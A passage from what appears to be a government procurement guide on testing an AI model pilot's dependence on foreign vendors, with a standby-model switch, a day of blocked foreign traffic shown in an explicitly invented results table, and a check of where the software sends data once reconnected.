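The day on the second model is a substitution test. At eight in the morning, the gateway sends all the pilot's requests to the standby model, and staff time how long clerks wait for normal answers. With all 40 agencies in service, each hour of delay would leave about 12,500 requests unanswered. Staff should also run the standing test letters through the standby in every language and list the uses that fail. A summary may need only a reworded instruction, but an application that relies on one vendor's special format for tool calls, like DoorDash's embedded model, may need months of rebuilding, which costs much less if the problem is found while only four agencies use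 the application.

The substitution test leaves the foreign connection in place, so it can miss other services that the assistant depends on. On another day, the network team blocks all traffic between the pilot system and addresses outside the country. The hosted model will fail at once, as expected. The invented results below show what else might happen:

| Time | What clerks noticed | Cause | Repair |
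|---|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | A pause of four minutes | The gateway switched to the second model | None |
| 8.20 | Some staff couldn't log in | The login service checked passwords with a server abroad | Add a domestic login service |
| 10.45 | Scanned letters came back blank | The application sent scans to a foreign text-recognition service | Install a local one |
| 15.10 | Every request failed | The gateway's own licence check had expired after seven hours | Obtain a licence that works offline |

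A one-hour test would have missed the last fault, which was the most serious. Some software keeps working for 30 days after it loses contact with its maker, so the ministry should also leave a test copy disconnected for six weeks. The ministry needs a plan for stopping the day's test early, with one person who can restore the connection if a clerk can't finish an urgent payment.

In the evening, the network team restores the connection and records where the machines send data in the first ten minutes, because software that has failed to connect to its developer's servers all day will usually try again immediately. If the machines contact an address that no bidder mentioned, the ministry should find out who owns it before signing.
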